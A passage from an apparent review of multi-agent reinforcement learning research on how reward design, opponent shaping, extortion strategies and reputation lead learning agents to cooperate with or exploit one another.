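The agents trained for 12.5 million time steps at each setting and then played ten games. At a weight of 1/2, rallies were slightly shorter than those between outright rivals, who had also learned to return the ball well. Somewhere between weights of 1/2 and 3/4, the agents began to keep the ball in play almost indefinitely by moving both paddles to the top edge of the screen and hitting the ball straight across. At the edge, a random move could take a paddle in only one direction, and the paddle moved back on the next step. The agents didn't always learn to do this, so the standard deviations at the two highest weights are nearly as large as the averages or larger. Tampuu and colleagues suspect that a learning algorithm with more accurate estimates of future reward might have cooperated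 at lower weights.

When ρ was zero or below, nothing in the game earned a positive reward, so the agents learned not to serve. Play resumed only when a random move launched the ball, which took about 400 frames.

### One prosocial agent in a stag hunt

Both Pong players always had the same reward, but a developer often controls only one of the agents. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked whether a developer who cares only about their own agent's payoff can still benefit from rewarding that agent for its partner's payoff too.

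In a stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt or to forage. In their basic version, foraging pays 1 whatever the other does, hunting together pays 2 each, and hunting alone pays some lower amount *g*. Neither player gains by abandoning a joint hunt, so the game has no temptation of the kind found in the prisoner's dilemma. The obstacle is the risk of hunting alone. The prosocial agents trained on

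(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward,

and the experiments compared α = 0 with α = 1/2, which is the same as *a* = 1.

When *g* = −2, for example, a selfish player that expects its partner to hunt with probability *p* gets an average of 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from hunting, so it should hunt only if *p* is at least 3/4. At α = 1/2 the threshold drops to 3/8, because the player also counts the harm it does by leaving its partner to hunt alone. The threshold matters for learners because each time one player forages, the other becomes less confident that its partner will hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. In their simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two.

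The prosocial agent's owner gains here for much the same reason as in strategic delegation, but the partner only has to learn from the agent's actions over many rounds, rather than see the agent's weight. If the partner can't adapt, a selfish agent does better.

The benefit shrank in larger and more complicated games. With five players arranged in a star, making only the central one prosocial helped a great deal, but when all five were connected to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another game, each of five players chose an effort level from 0 to 5, and the group's reward depended on the lowest choice. Players coordinated poorly in this game even when all five were prosocial.

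A version on a 5 × 5 grid shows how the learning process can hinder cooperation. A stag chased the nearest agent. Agents received 5 each for catching it together, a penalty for touching it alone, and 1 for a plant. Making one agent prosocial made little difference, because a reward can only reinforce behaviour that the agent happens to try. Early in training, the agent being chased usually ran into the stag alone, and so learned to avoid it before it had much experience of joint catches.

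Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend keeping α at or below 1/2. Above that, an agent may sacrifice its own payoff even when the partner gains less than the agent gives up. They also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, where defecting does bring a higher payoff.

### Guilt, envy and fines

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took up the harder case. They adapted a model of fairness that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had published in 1999, and trained agents on

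own reward − α × (how far others are ahead) − β × (how far the agent is ahead).

Each bracket is an average over all the other agents, and any agent it doesn't apply to counts as zero. Since agents collect rewards at different moments, the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards count for less.

The α term is a simple model of envy, which is hostility that applies only while the agent is behind, and the β term is a simple model of guilt, which is goodwill that applies only while the agent is ahead. Mao and colleagues later gave the guilt term to their tall fruit-picking agents. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With two players, those values amount to *a* = −5/6 for an agent that is behind and about +0.05 for one that is ahead.

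Groups of five agents played two games in which they collected apples worth 1 each. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing, so some agents have to leave the apples to clean the river. Agents in both games can fire a beam that takes 1 from their own reward and 50 from the target's. Selfish learners did badly in both games.

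Guilt worked well in Cleanup. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, and the group collected far more than selfish agents did. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. Envy did not help in Cleanup but helped a great deal in Harvest, where one envious agent among four selfish ones was enough to stop the others from stripping the orchard.

The envious agent did this by fining other agents. With α = 5 and four other agents, it loses 1.25 points for every point that any one of them is ahead. If we ignore the fading of old rewards, giving up 1 point to fine an agent is worthwhile once the target leads by about four points, even if the envious agent also trails the other three. Agents that harvest too fast pull ahead, so they get fined. Selfish learners fail to connect overharvesting with the damage it does much later, but a fine arrives while the agent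 is still overharvesting. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, the benefit disappeared.

Hostility sustained cooperation in Harvest, while goodwill barely did. The envious agent fines others out of spite, because its reward rises when they fall back, and deterrence is a by-product. Whether that deterrence helps the group depends on the game. Agents in Harvest avoid fines by leaving apples alone, which is what the group needs. In Cleanup, an agent that has fallen behind can't catch up by fining others, and fines don't make cleaning more attractive.

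Harvest groups also lost a huge share of what they collected to fines from this policing. The same envy term produced purely destructive behaviour in a simpler test. Two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed whatever its neighbour had not yet collected, though it gained no apples by doing so. Selfish agents left the button alone, but envious ones pressed it.

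Agents with a guilt term in their reward solved Cleanup without wasting reward on fines, but only when most of the group had the term. Hughes and colleagues describe these guilty agents as quite exploitable.

Other researchers soon tried related rewards. *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2019) made an agent's reward worth less when the other agent got more, which is close to envy. Two players had to settle who would get the better of two prizes, and they learned to cooperate sooner with this change. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) instead let agents learn to reward each other. In Cleanup, these agents divided the work and did better than inequity-averse ones.

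*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fairness reward failed to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, and failed again with rescaled payoffs. The formula suggests why. Defecting against a cooperator earns 0 instead of −1 but puts the agent 3 points ahead, so cooperating is better only if β, the weight on guilt, is above 1/3. That is far higher than the value that worked best for Hughes and colleagues. Against a defector, cooperating earns −3 and leaves the agent 3 points behind, so envy gives it another reason to defect. The game has no beam, so envy can't lead to punishment and only makes being exploited worse.

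Altmann and colleagues propose a scheme in which agents exchange differences in reward. An agent that did at least as well as it expected announces its reward. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the announced one. The announcer adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. Suppose a defector announces 0 to a cooperator it has exploited, whose average is −3. The difference is −3, so the two swap rewards. Defecting against a cooperator now brings −3 instead of 0, and cooperating against a defector brings 0 instead of −3, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

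The scheme still works when the payoffs are scaled up or down, because the differences change with them. The rewards that agents learn to give each other don't adjust this way, and in the same tests those agents stopped cooperating when the payoffs changed. But the scheme works only if every agent takes part and reports honestly, so it is closer to an agreement than to an attitude.

### Populations with mixed attitudes

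Agents from different developers will rarely share one reward. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 30 agents and put them together in randomly drawn groups of five. They borrowed a concept from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how a person likes to see rewards divided. Each agent trained on

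own reward − *w* × |target angle − actual angle|.

The actual angle is the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own. It is 0° if the agent gains and the others get nothing, 45° if the agent's reward equals their average, and 90° if they gain and the agent gets nothing. The target is 0° for a selfish agent and 90° for an altruist.

The angle depends on how rewards are divided, not on how large they are, so this isn't a weight on the others' payoffs. An agent with a target of 45° satisfies the second term equally well whether everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 100.

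The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which each patch of apples dies once agents pick it bare. The table gives the average total reward for several kinds of population, with equality in brackets. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
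| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

The all-altruist populations were productive and very unequal. Every agent was rewarded for letting others receive the apples, but some agents had to receive them. Most agents specialised in helping and a few in taking, although all had the same reward. Two agents with *a* = 1/2 similarly settled into opposite roles in the prisoner's dilemma.

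McKee and colleagues credit diversity with avoiding this. The typical agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones, with a median of 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. However, the uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, while the mixed ones had averages from 15° to 75°. The two designs overlap only at 45°, where mixing made little difference. Without a uniform population at 75°, it is hard to say how much of the mixed populations' success at that average came from variety and how much from agents that were slightly less than fully altruistic.

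The agents' individual behaviour is clearer evidence that the reward term worked. McKee and colleagues observed one successful mixed population in each game for 100 episodes. Agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch, stayed further from others, cleaned more of the river, and started cleaning while there were still apples to pick. But agents tended to act somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

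None of these agents had a hostile target. Baker (2020) randomised agents' social preferences to study how teams form. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) mixed well-meaning agents with antisocial ones. They used nine rewards, eight of them in opposite pairs.

| Type | Reward | Opposite type and its reward |
|---|---|---|
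| Selfish | own payoff | none |
| Utilitarian | own + other's payoff | Anti-utilitarian: −(own + other's payoff) |
| Rule-following | −5 for defecting against an agent that last cooperated | Malicious: +5 for the same act |
| Equality | 1 − (difference in payoffs ÷ their sum) | Inequality: difference in payoffs ÷ their sum |
| Kind | +5 for cooperating | Aggressive: +5 for defecting |

Only the selfish and utilitarian rewards fit the formula for *a*, with weights of 0 and 1. The kind, aggressive, rule-following and malicious types get rewards for particular acts, regardless of how those acts affect anyone's payoff. The anti-utilitarian agent doesn't fit because it counts everyone's gains, including its own, as losses.

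Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' most recent moves, picked a partner, and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority reached about 70% cooperation. Populations with an anti-utilitarian majority cooperated least.

The rule-followers almost always cooperated, but populations with a majority of them reached only about 60% cooperation because they kept choosing anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, who exploited them. They chose these partners because of their reward, which was based on a rule that an agent can break only by defecting against a cooperator. Training included occasional random moves, so an agent paired with a cooperator could break the rule by accident, while no move breaks it against a partner that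 always defects. The rule-followers scored well on the reward they trained on but earned the lowest game payoffs of any type.

Well-meaning agents generally earned less in the game than selfish and antisocial ones. A developer who kept the highest earners from this population would therefore tend to discard the agents that sustained cooperation. The selfish agents mostly defected, but they cooperated close to 40% of the time when the majority valued equality.

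Liebana, Lozano Iglesias and colleagues also found this dependence in *Emergent Collective Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Attitudes* (2026). They gave agents individualistic, competitive or cooperative rewards in a game modelled on Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen, and built a simplified mathematical model of learning with similar rewards. In both, different combinations of attitudes led to distinct kinds of group behaviour, and agents with the same attitude learned different policies depending on the attitudes of the others. The results, which Liebana and colleagues call preliminary, agree with what happened to the selfish agents in Tennant's populations. A designer who tests an agent among cooperative partners learns little about what the same reward would produce among competitive ones.

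### New partners and new games

In nearly all these experiments, agents played the game they had trained on, with partners from the same training run. The comparisons with selfish agents show that changing the reward changed behaviour under those conditions, but not that the agents learned a general attitude they would take elsewhere.

An agent's intended attitude sometimes fails to affect its partner as planned, even in the same game. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used a small simulated kitchen with three chefs, who worked two at a time and some of whom got in each other's way. The aim was to infer each chef's motives from its behaviour and then build a partner with any chosen attitude, from adversarial to altruistic. With one existing method, raising the partner's intended altruism didn't help the chef and sometimes left it worse off. With the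 study's own method, the more altruistic partners were more helpful. An "altruistic" label therefore needs to be checked against the rewards the agent's partners receive.

Testing for carry-over requires partners the agent hasn't met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a set of such tests, in which a trained agent plays a familiar game with unfamiliar agents and can't learn any further. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), a follow-up to the work of McKee and colleagues, still described the link between diverse preferences and success with new partners as under-explored.

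Even a largely shared reward may not produce a good partner. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), two agents carried onions to a cooking pot. Both received 1 when either picked up an onion and 10 when either delivered one, but each lost 0.2 for its own steps. The experimenters measured how much worse agents did with new partners than with those they had trained with. One standard method trains an agent with a pool of ready-made partners to prepare it for strangers. Here it produced a free-rider, because an agent with capable partners can collect the shared reward while they do the walking and take the penalty.

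The test closest to current AI agents also changed the game the agents played. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to run organisations of up to nine copies of itself on tasks such as programming and financial analysis. The main reward was the total that all the copies earned, and every copy got the same credit for it, so each in effect had a weight of +1 on every teammate. The copies offered each other more help as training went on.

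Zarov and colleagues then put versions of the model from different stages of training into separate social games. Later versions showed less spite towards other groups. They kept cooperating where rules enforced it or where it benefited them within the episode, but cooperated less where cooperation depended on trust. The clearest case was an eight-player stag hunt, which succeeded only if at least six players chose the stag. After only four did so in the first round, agents from late in training argued that relying on the others was too risky and took the safe option.

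Peysakhovich and Lerer found the opposite when they wrote goodwill into the reward of the stag hunt itself. Goodwill that helps agents coordinate in the game they trained on does not necessarily make them trusting in another game. But Zarov and colleagues didn't train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the decline may have come from the tasks rather than the shared reward.

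## Experiments in which self-interested learners turn cooperative or hostile

An agent rewarded only for its own score has no built-in goodwill or hostility, but it can learn to help or attack other agents if doing so raises its score. What it learns depends on the game, its learning method, and the other agents it trains with.

### Fighting over apples and hunting together

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of self-interested agents in two small grid worlds. Cooperating in these worlds takes many steps, and an agent has to learn how to do it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it is a single move.

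In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Hitting a rival earns nothing, but an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. The experimenters varied how quickly apples grew back and how long agents stayed out. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and counted how often the agents fired.

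Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the rival out for longer, because a hit then gained them more apples. For example, if one apple appears every 10 steps and the agents share them equally, removing the rival for 50 steps gives the attacker five apples instead of 2.5, which is worth a few steps of aiming. Removing the rival for 5 steps gains only a quarter of an apple. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, removing the rival gained nothing, and the agents learned to leave each other alone.

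These agents' only reward was apples, and they attacked less where attacking brought fewer extra apples, so the attacks are not evidence of spite. A spiteful agent would have a reason to keep attacking even when apples were plentiful, because attacking would still hurt its rival. An agent trained where apples were scarce might also keep attacking if moved to a world where they were plentiful, but that could be habit. Leibo and colleagues say their model covers only the part of cooperative behaviour that arises by habit.

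In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. The agents made more joint captures when the bonus for hunting together or the allowed distance was larger. Some met first and hunted side by side, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

To compare the games, the experimenters took policies from the most and least cooperative settings, played them against each other, and put the average scores in a payoff table. Both games produced tables with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, which alone would suggest similar behaviour in both, but giving the agents larger neural networks had opposite effects. Larger networks made agents hunt together more in Wolfpack but made them more aggressive in Gathering. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and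 colleagues, 2017) reports that the effect in Gathering held at every level of scarcity.

The difference comes from which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, attacking is harder because it requires aiming at a moving rival, while picking apples peacefully hardly depends on the other agent. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder because it requires coordination, while a wolf can catch prey alone without paying attention to the other wolf. A larger network can learn the harder behaviour. Greater capability therefore made agents better at whichever complicated behaviour earned rewards, with no consistent effect on how they treated each other.

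### Why independent learners end up defecting

The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack are independent learners, meaning each one's learning algorithm treats the other agent as part of the environment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, independent learners usually end up defecting against each other, even though both would do better if they played tit for tat.

In one version of the game, each player can give up 1 point per round to give the other 2. Each player gains 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the defector gains 2. Players remember the previous round.

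An independent learning algorithm estimates how an agent's score would change if its own policy changed slightly and the other agent's stayed the same. Early in training, both policies are close to random, so each player's next move hardly depends on what the other just did. Cooperating lowers a player's score by 1 and brings almost nothing in return, so both players' algorithms make it less likely. As cooperation becomes rare, returning it affects a player's score less and less, so training stops reinforcing that response. Once both players always defect, neither can raise its score by changing its policy alone.

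A two-number model makes this more precise. Call one player the responder. It cooperates with probability *k* if the other player has just cooperated, and defects otherwise. Call the other player the learner. It cooperates with probability *p* in every round. Over a long game, their average scores per round are

responder: 2*p* − *kp*

learner: 2*kp* − *p*.

Each time the learner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 2*k* on average, so cooperating is worthwhile only if *k* is above 1/2. But for any fixed *p*, the responder does better with a lower *k*. If the two learn independently, starting from *k* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.5, *k* and *p* both fall, and the learner ends up never cooperating.

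In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested independent learners in this game, with 2 subtracted from every payoff so that mutual cooperation was worth −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, the learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the score for mutual defection. They had exact information about how small changes in their policies would affect their scores, so noise didn't cause this result. They failed to cooperate because their algorithm ignored how their behaviour affected what the other player learned.

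### Taking the other agent's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, adds that effect. It was the first of a family of methods called opponent shaping. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected scores. An independent learner changes θ₁ by

δ ∇₁V₁,

where ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which changing θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and δ sets the size of the step. A LOLA agent instead maximises the score it expects after the other agent has taken one learning step of its own, η∇₂V₂. For small steps, this changes θ₁ by

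δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂].

The added term is the product of ∇₂V₁, which measures how much agent 1's score depends on agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂, which measures how a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.

In the two-number model, the responder's score rises by 2 − *k* for each unit increase in *p*, and each unit increase in *k* adds 2 to the learner's incentive to cooperate. LOLA therefore changes *k* in proportion to

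−*p* + η × (2 − *k*) × 2.

At *k* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.5, independent learning gives −0.5, so *k* falls. With η = 0.5, the added term is 1.6 and the total is +1.1, so *k* rises. Once *k* passes 1/2, the learner gains by cooperating, so *p* rises too. When *p* reaches 1, the total is 1 − *k*, so *k* keeps rising until it reaches 1. The responder then always returns cooperation, as tit for tat does, and both players get 1.

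The added term is zero if the game lasts only one round or if players can't remember the previous round, because agent 1's policy then has no effect on agent 2's incentive to cooperate.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, and 81% of their policies were consistent with tit for tat. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17. Neither agent put any weight on the other's score. Their conditional cooperation emerged from training, without anyone programming tit for tat into them.

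Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its actions.

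LOLA must know or estimate the other agent's policy and payoffs, and it assumes that the other agent is an independent learner. This assumption is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, because each agent acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return.

In the game of chicken, this can lead to heavy losses for both agents. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, it loses 1 point and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, each loses 100. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that LOLA agents tend to go straight to make the other swerve. This worked against most other learners, but two LOLA agents crashed so often that they averaged −85.96. Each had learned to make a threat that helped it only if the other gave way,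 though neither was hostile in the sense of gaining from the other's loss.

### Learning to extort

An agent that can influence what another agent learns can take most of the gains. In the two-number model, a responder with *k* = 1 gets 1 from a learner that always cooperates. If the responder lowers *k* to 0.6, the learner still gains by cooperating, but it gets only 0.2 while the responder gets 1.4. The responder's score is seven times the learner's however often the learner cooperates, so the learner can raise its own score only by raising the responder's much more. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered such strategies, known as extortion, in 2012.

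LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu and colleagues developed a method, M-FOS, that learns to shape an opponent over a much longer period. It treats a series of games as one larger game, in which each "move" is the policy to use in the next game. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds the sequence of policies that gives the highest total score, in this case over 100 updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS receives both players' current policies as input, but it doesn't require information about how the opponent learns. The table gives average scores per round from Lu and colleagues' tournament, which used Foerster and colleagues' payoffs.

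| Agents | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner and its copy | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and its copy | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| LOLA and independent learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and independent learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and its copy | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The independent learner did better against LOLA than against its own copy, so shaping can leave both sides better off. Against M-FOS it got −2.14, although it could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner was cooperating often, then alternated between extorting it and defecting. The learner changed its policy a little at a time, so it always reacted too late. Against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and play the best reply to it, M-FOS settled on something close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged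 −0.71.

The result against LOLA is less solid. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better score. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA both got about −1.

The most recent method needs even less information. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to act as an agent's learning algorithm and maximise the agent's score over a series of 100 matches. After each match, the network uses the moves and the agent's own rewards and payoff table to update the agent's policy. It has no access to the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning method.

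In tests of the shaper against an independent learner, both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in 16.4%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, those rates give the shaper about 4.4 per round and the learner about 0.6, which is less than the 1 it could guarantee itself by always defecting. When the experimenters replayed each series with the shaper using its final policy in every match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The shaper was therefore getting the learner to cooperate by changing its own policy over time.

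Two copies of the shaper ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds, but not purely out of self-interest. Whenever copies trained against each other, Lee and colleagues gave each the average of both scores, which amounts to giving each a weight of +1 on the other's payoff.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

A method for exploiting others can produce cooperation when two agents both use it, and the two-number model suggests why. A player that faces an extorter with *k* = 0.6 loses 1 each time it cooperates and gets back 1.2 on average, so it gains by cooperating more, even if it is also trying to extort the other player. If both players extort in this way, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

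In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained "learning-aware" agents to play the prisoner's dilemma. These agents remember many successive games, so they can detect how a co-player changes from one game to the next. They learned to extort independent learners, but when two of the extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

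Learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other in groups that also contained independent learners, but got stuck in mutual defection in groups made up only of their own kind. Learning-aware agents updated their policies only after a long series of games, so in those groups they never saw a co-player learn during a series and couldn't discover that their own behaviour could influence that learning. In mixed groups, playing against the short-sighted independent learners taught them that they could do better than defect, and playing against each other taught them not to be too greedy.

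Meulemans and colleagues use the same idea to explain LOLA. When a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the opponent it simulates stays close to the real one, which is also a shaper. When it looks 20 steps ahead, the simulated opponent turns into an ordinary independent learner, unlike the real one, so the LOLA agent learns extortion. Two such agents try to extort each other, and both do badly.

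The next experiment used a two-player version of Cleanup, the game in which someone has to clean a river for apples to grow. An agent can also "zap" the other, which freezes it for a while. The learning-aware agents got independent learners to zap less and to do more than their share of the cleaning. The independent learners still earned more than they did against agents trained by earlier shaping methods, because there were more apples to collect. When paired with each other, the learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained by those earlier methods did.

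All these methods need one agent to watch or predict how another's training changes its policy. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that standard reinforcement learning can be enough if the agents are sequence models, the broad type of network that includes language models. A sequence model can adapt to a co-player during a game by in-context learning, which means it uses the history of moves so far without changing its weights.

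Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half the games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple programs that cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms.

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process one stage at a time. An agent trained only against the random programs learned to identify its opponent within a game and switch to the best reply. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that agent learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt. When two extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

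Cooperation disappeared when the experimenters removed the random programs, because the agents then had no reason to learn to adapt. It also disappeared when the experimenters told each agent what it was playing against. The agents had cooperated because each had to work out how to respond from the other's moves, which let the other influence it. Tennenholtz's readable programs, by contrast, cooperate because they can recognise each other. Making agents easier to identify could therefore help cooperation in one system and remove the basis for it in another.

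### Reputation and choice of partner

Shaping depends on meeting the same agent many times. In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, but it can still have a reason to cooperate if others learn how it behaved.

Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by *c* and raises the other agent's by *b*, and an agent values a reward in the next round at γ times the same reward now. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that when agents can almost always see each other's reputations, eight cooperative strategies are stable if γ is greater than *c*/*b*. This condition is much like the one in the two-number model. In simulations, agents that started by always defecting could learn each of the eight strategies.

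Even when cooperation is stable, learners may not reach it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that learners with public reputations didn't cooperate unless the population included some agents with fixed strategies, or the learners received an extra bonus. Preliminary results in Chiva Gil's *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are more encouraging. He simulated 500 learners that met in random pairs for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each could see its own reputation and its partner's, and a central rule updated reputations after every round. The table shows the reputation an agent got under four such rules.

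| Rule | Cooperates with good agent | Cooperates with bad agent | Defects against good agent | Defects against bad agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Image scoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

The two rules that worked let an agent defect against a defector and keep its good reputation. Under image scoring and shunning, punishing a defector damages an agent's reputation as much as exploiting a cooperator does. Even under the successful rules, cooperation spread only after enough agents had begun to treat good and bad partners differently, and whether that happened depended heavily on the learning algorithm.

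In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten agents learned, without a central rule, both how to judge others and how to act on those judgements. Each agent shared its judgements with its neighbours in a network. The agents learned to cooperate, while agents trained with a standard algorithm defected. Cooperation fell when agents couldn't hear their neighbours' judgements, and never emerged when they couldn't use their own experience. However, training did push the agents towards agreement by penalising judgements that strayed from the neighbours' average.

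The customs these agents developed were not always what people would call fair. In a fully connected network, agents tended to defect against partners they had recently cooperated with and to cooperate with partners they had recently defected against, which looks more like taking turns than rewarding good behaviour. In another test, a trained agent placed in a mixed group cooperated slightly less with unconditional cooperators because it could exploit them, but Song and colleagues observe that always defecting against them would have damaged its reputation with the others.

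An agent that can choose its opponents can also avoid defectors. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), each agent has one network for playing the prisoner's dilemma and another for picking an opponent. The agent trains the second network on the payoffs from the games that follow, which gives it a reason to look for cooperators. The rule-following agents in Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi's experiment had no such reason, because their reward didn't depend on their payoff.

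*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that partner choice promotes cooperation among learners under two well-known selection rules. It also proves that cooperation can emerge from an uncooperative start only if agents differ, because when all agents defect equally often, it makes no difference which one an agent picks. Cooperation also required varied partners in the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues and by Weis and colleagues, though for a different reason.

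### How much depends on the setting

Patience can lead agents to cooperate or to defect. Reputation can sustain cooperation only if agents put enough weight on future rewards. But in Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that put more weight on the future defected more. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this happened in Gathering because shooting a rival brings a reward only later, when the attacker has the apples to itself.

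Memory can make agents defect less, but it also makes exploitation possible. In both of Leibo's games, agents that trained on a larger store of past experience defected less. In Gathering, the extra experience helped agents dodge the beam more than aim it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) tested shapers in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. A shaper with a long memory won 0.9 per round from an independent learner, close to the maximum of 1, while one that remembered only the last round won almost nothing.

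An agent can learn behavior from one set of partners that works badly with another. In Lee and colleagues' tournament of the game of chicken, M-FOS and a similar method had trained only against independent learners, which give way, and both had learned to go straight. Lee and colleagues' own agent didn't yield to them, so they mostly crashed when they played it.

Many of the clearest results come from games with two players and two moves, and they often weaken in larger games. In the Coin Game, the learning rule that Lee and colleagues' network found was practically the same as ordinary independent learning, with no shaping. Song and colleagues found only a moderate gain from reputation in that game. Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS's training rule, which had produced cooperation with very simple policies, led to mutual defection when they used it to train sequence models. Some results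 are also hard to repeat. Lee and colleagues left two earlier methods out of their tournament because they couldn't reproduce the published results. M-FOS passed the same check, and did better in the Coin Game than its developers had reported.

The opponents in most shaping experiments are also unusually easy to shape, because they meet the same agent repeatedly and adjust their policies after every encounter. A language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so another agent can influence only how it behaves within its current context. The experiment by Weis and colleagues is therefore the most relevant to such agents, but it used small networks playing the prisoner's dilemma.

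## Whether agents with built-in friends and enemies form coalitions

When three or more agents meet, each has to choose whom to side with. A coalition is a group of agents that act together, though any of them could leave. A designer might try to produce a coalition by building in friends and enemies, so that each agent seeks out some agents and avoids others.

### Which groups hold together

The theory of hedonic games, which Drèze and Greenberg began in 1980, covers agents with built-in friends and enemies. Each agent ranks the groups it could belong to only by who else is in them. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) defines a partition of the agents into groups as stable if no set of agents would all prefer to leave their groups and form a new one together.

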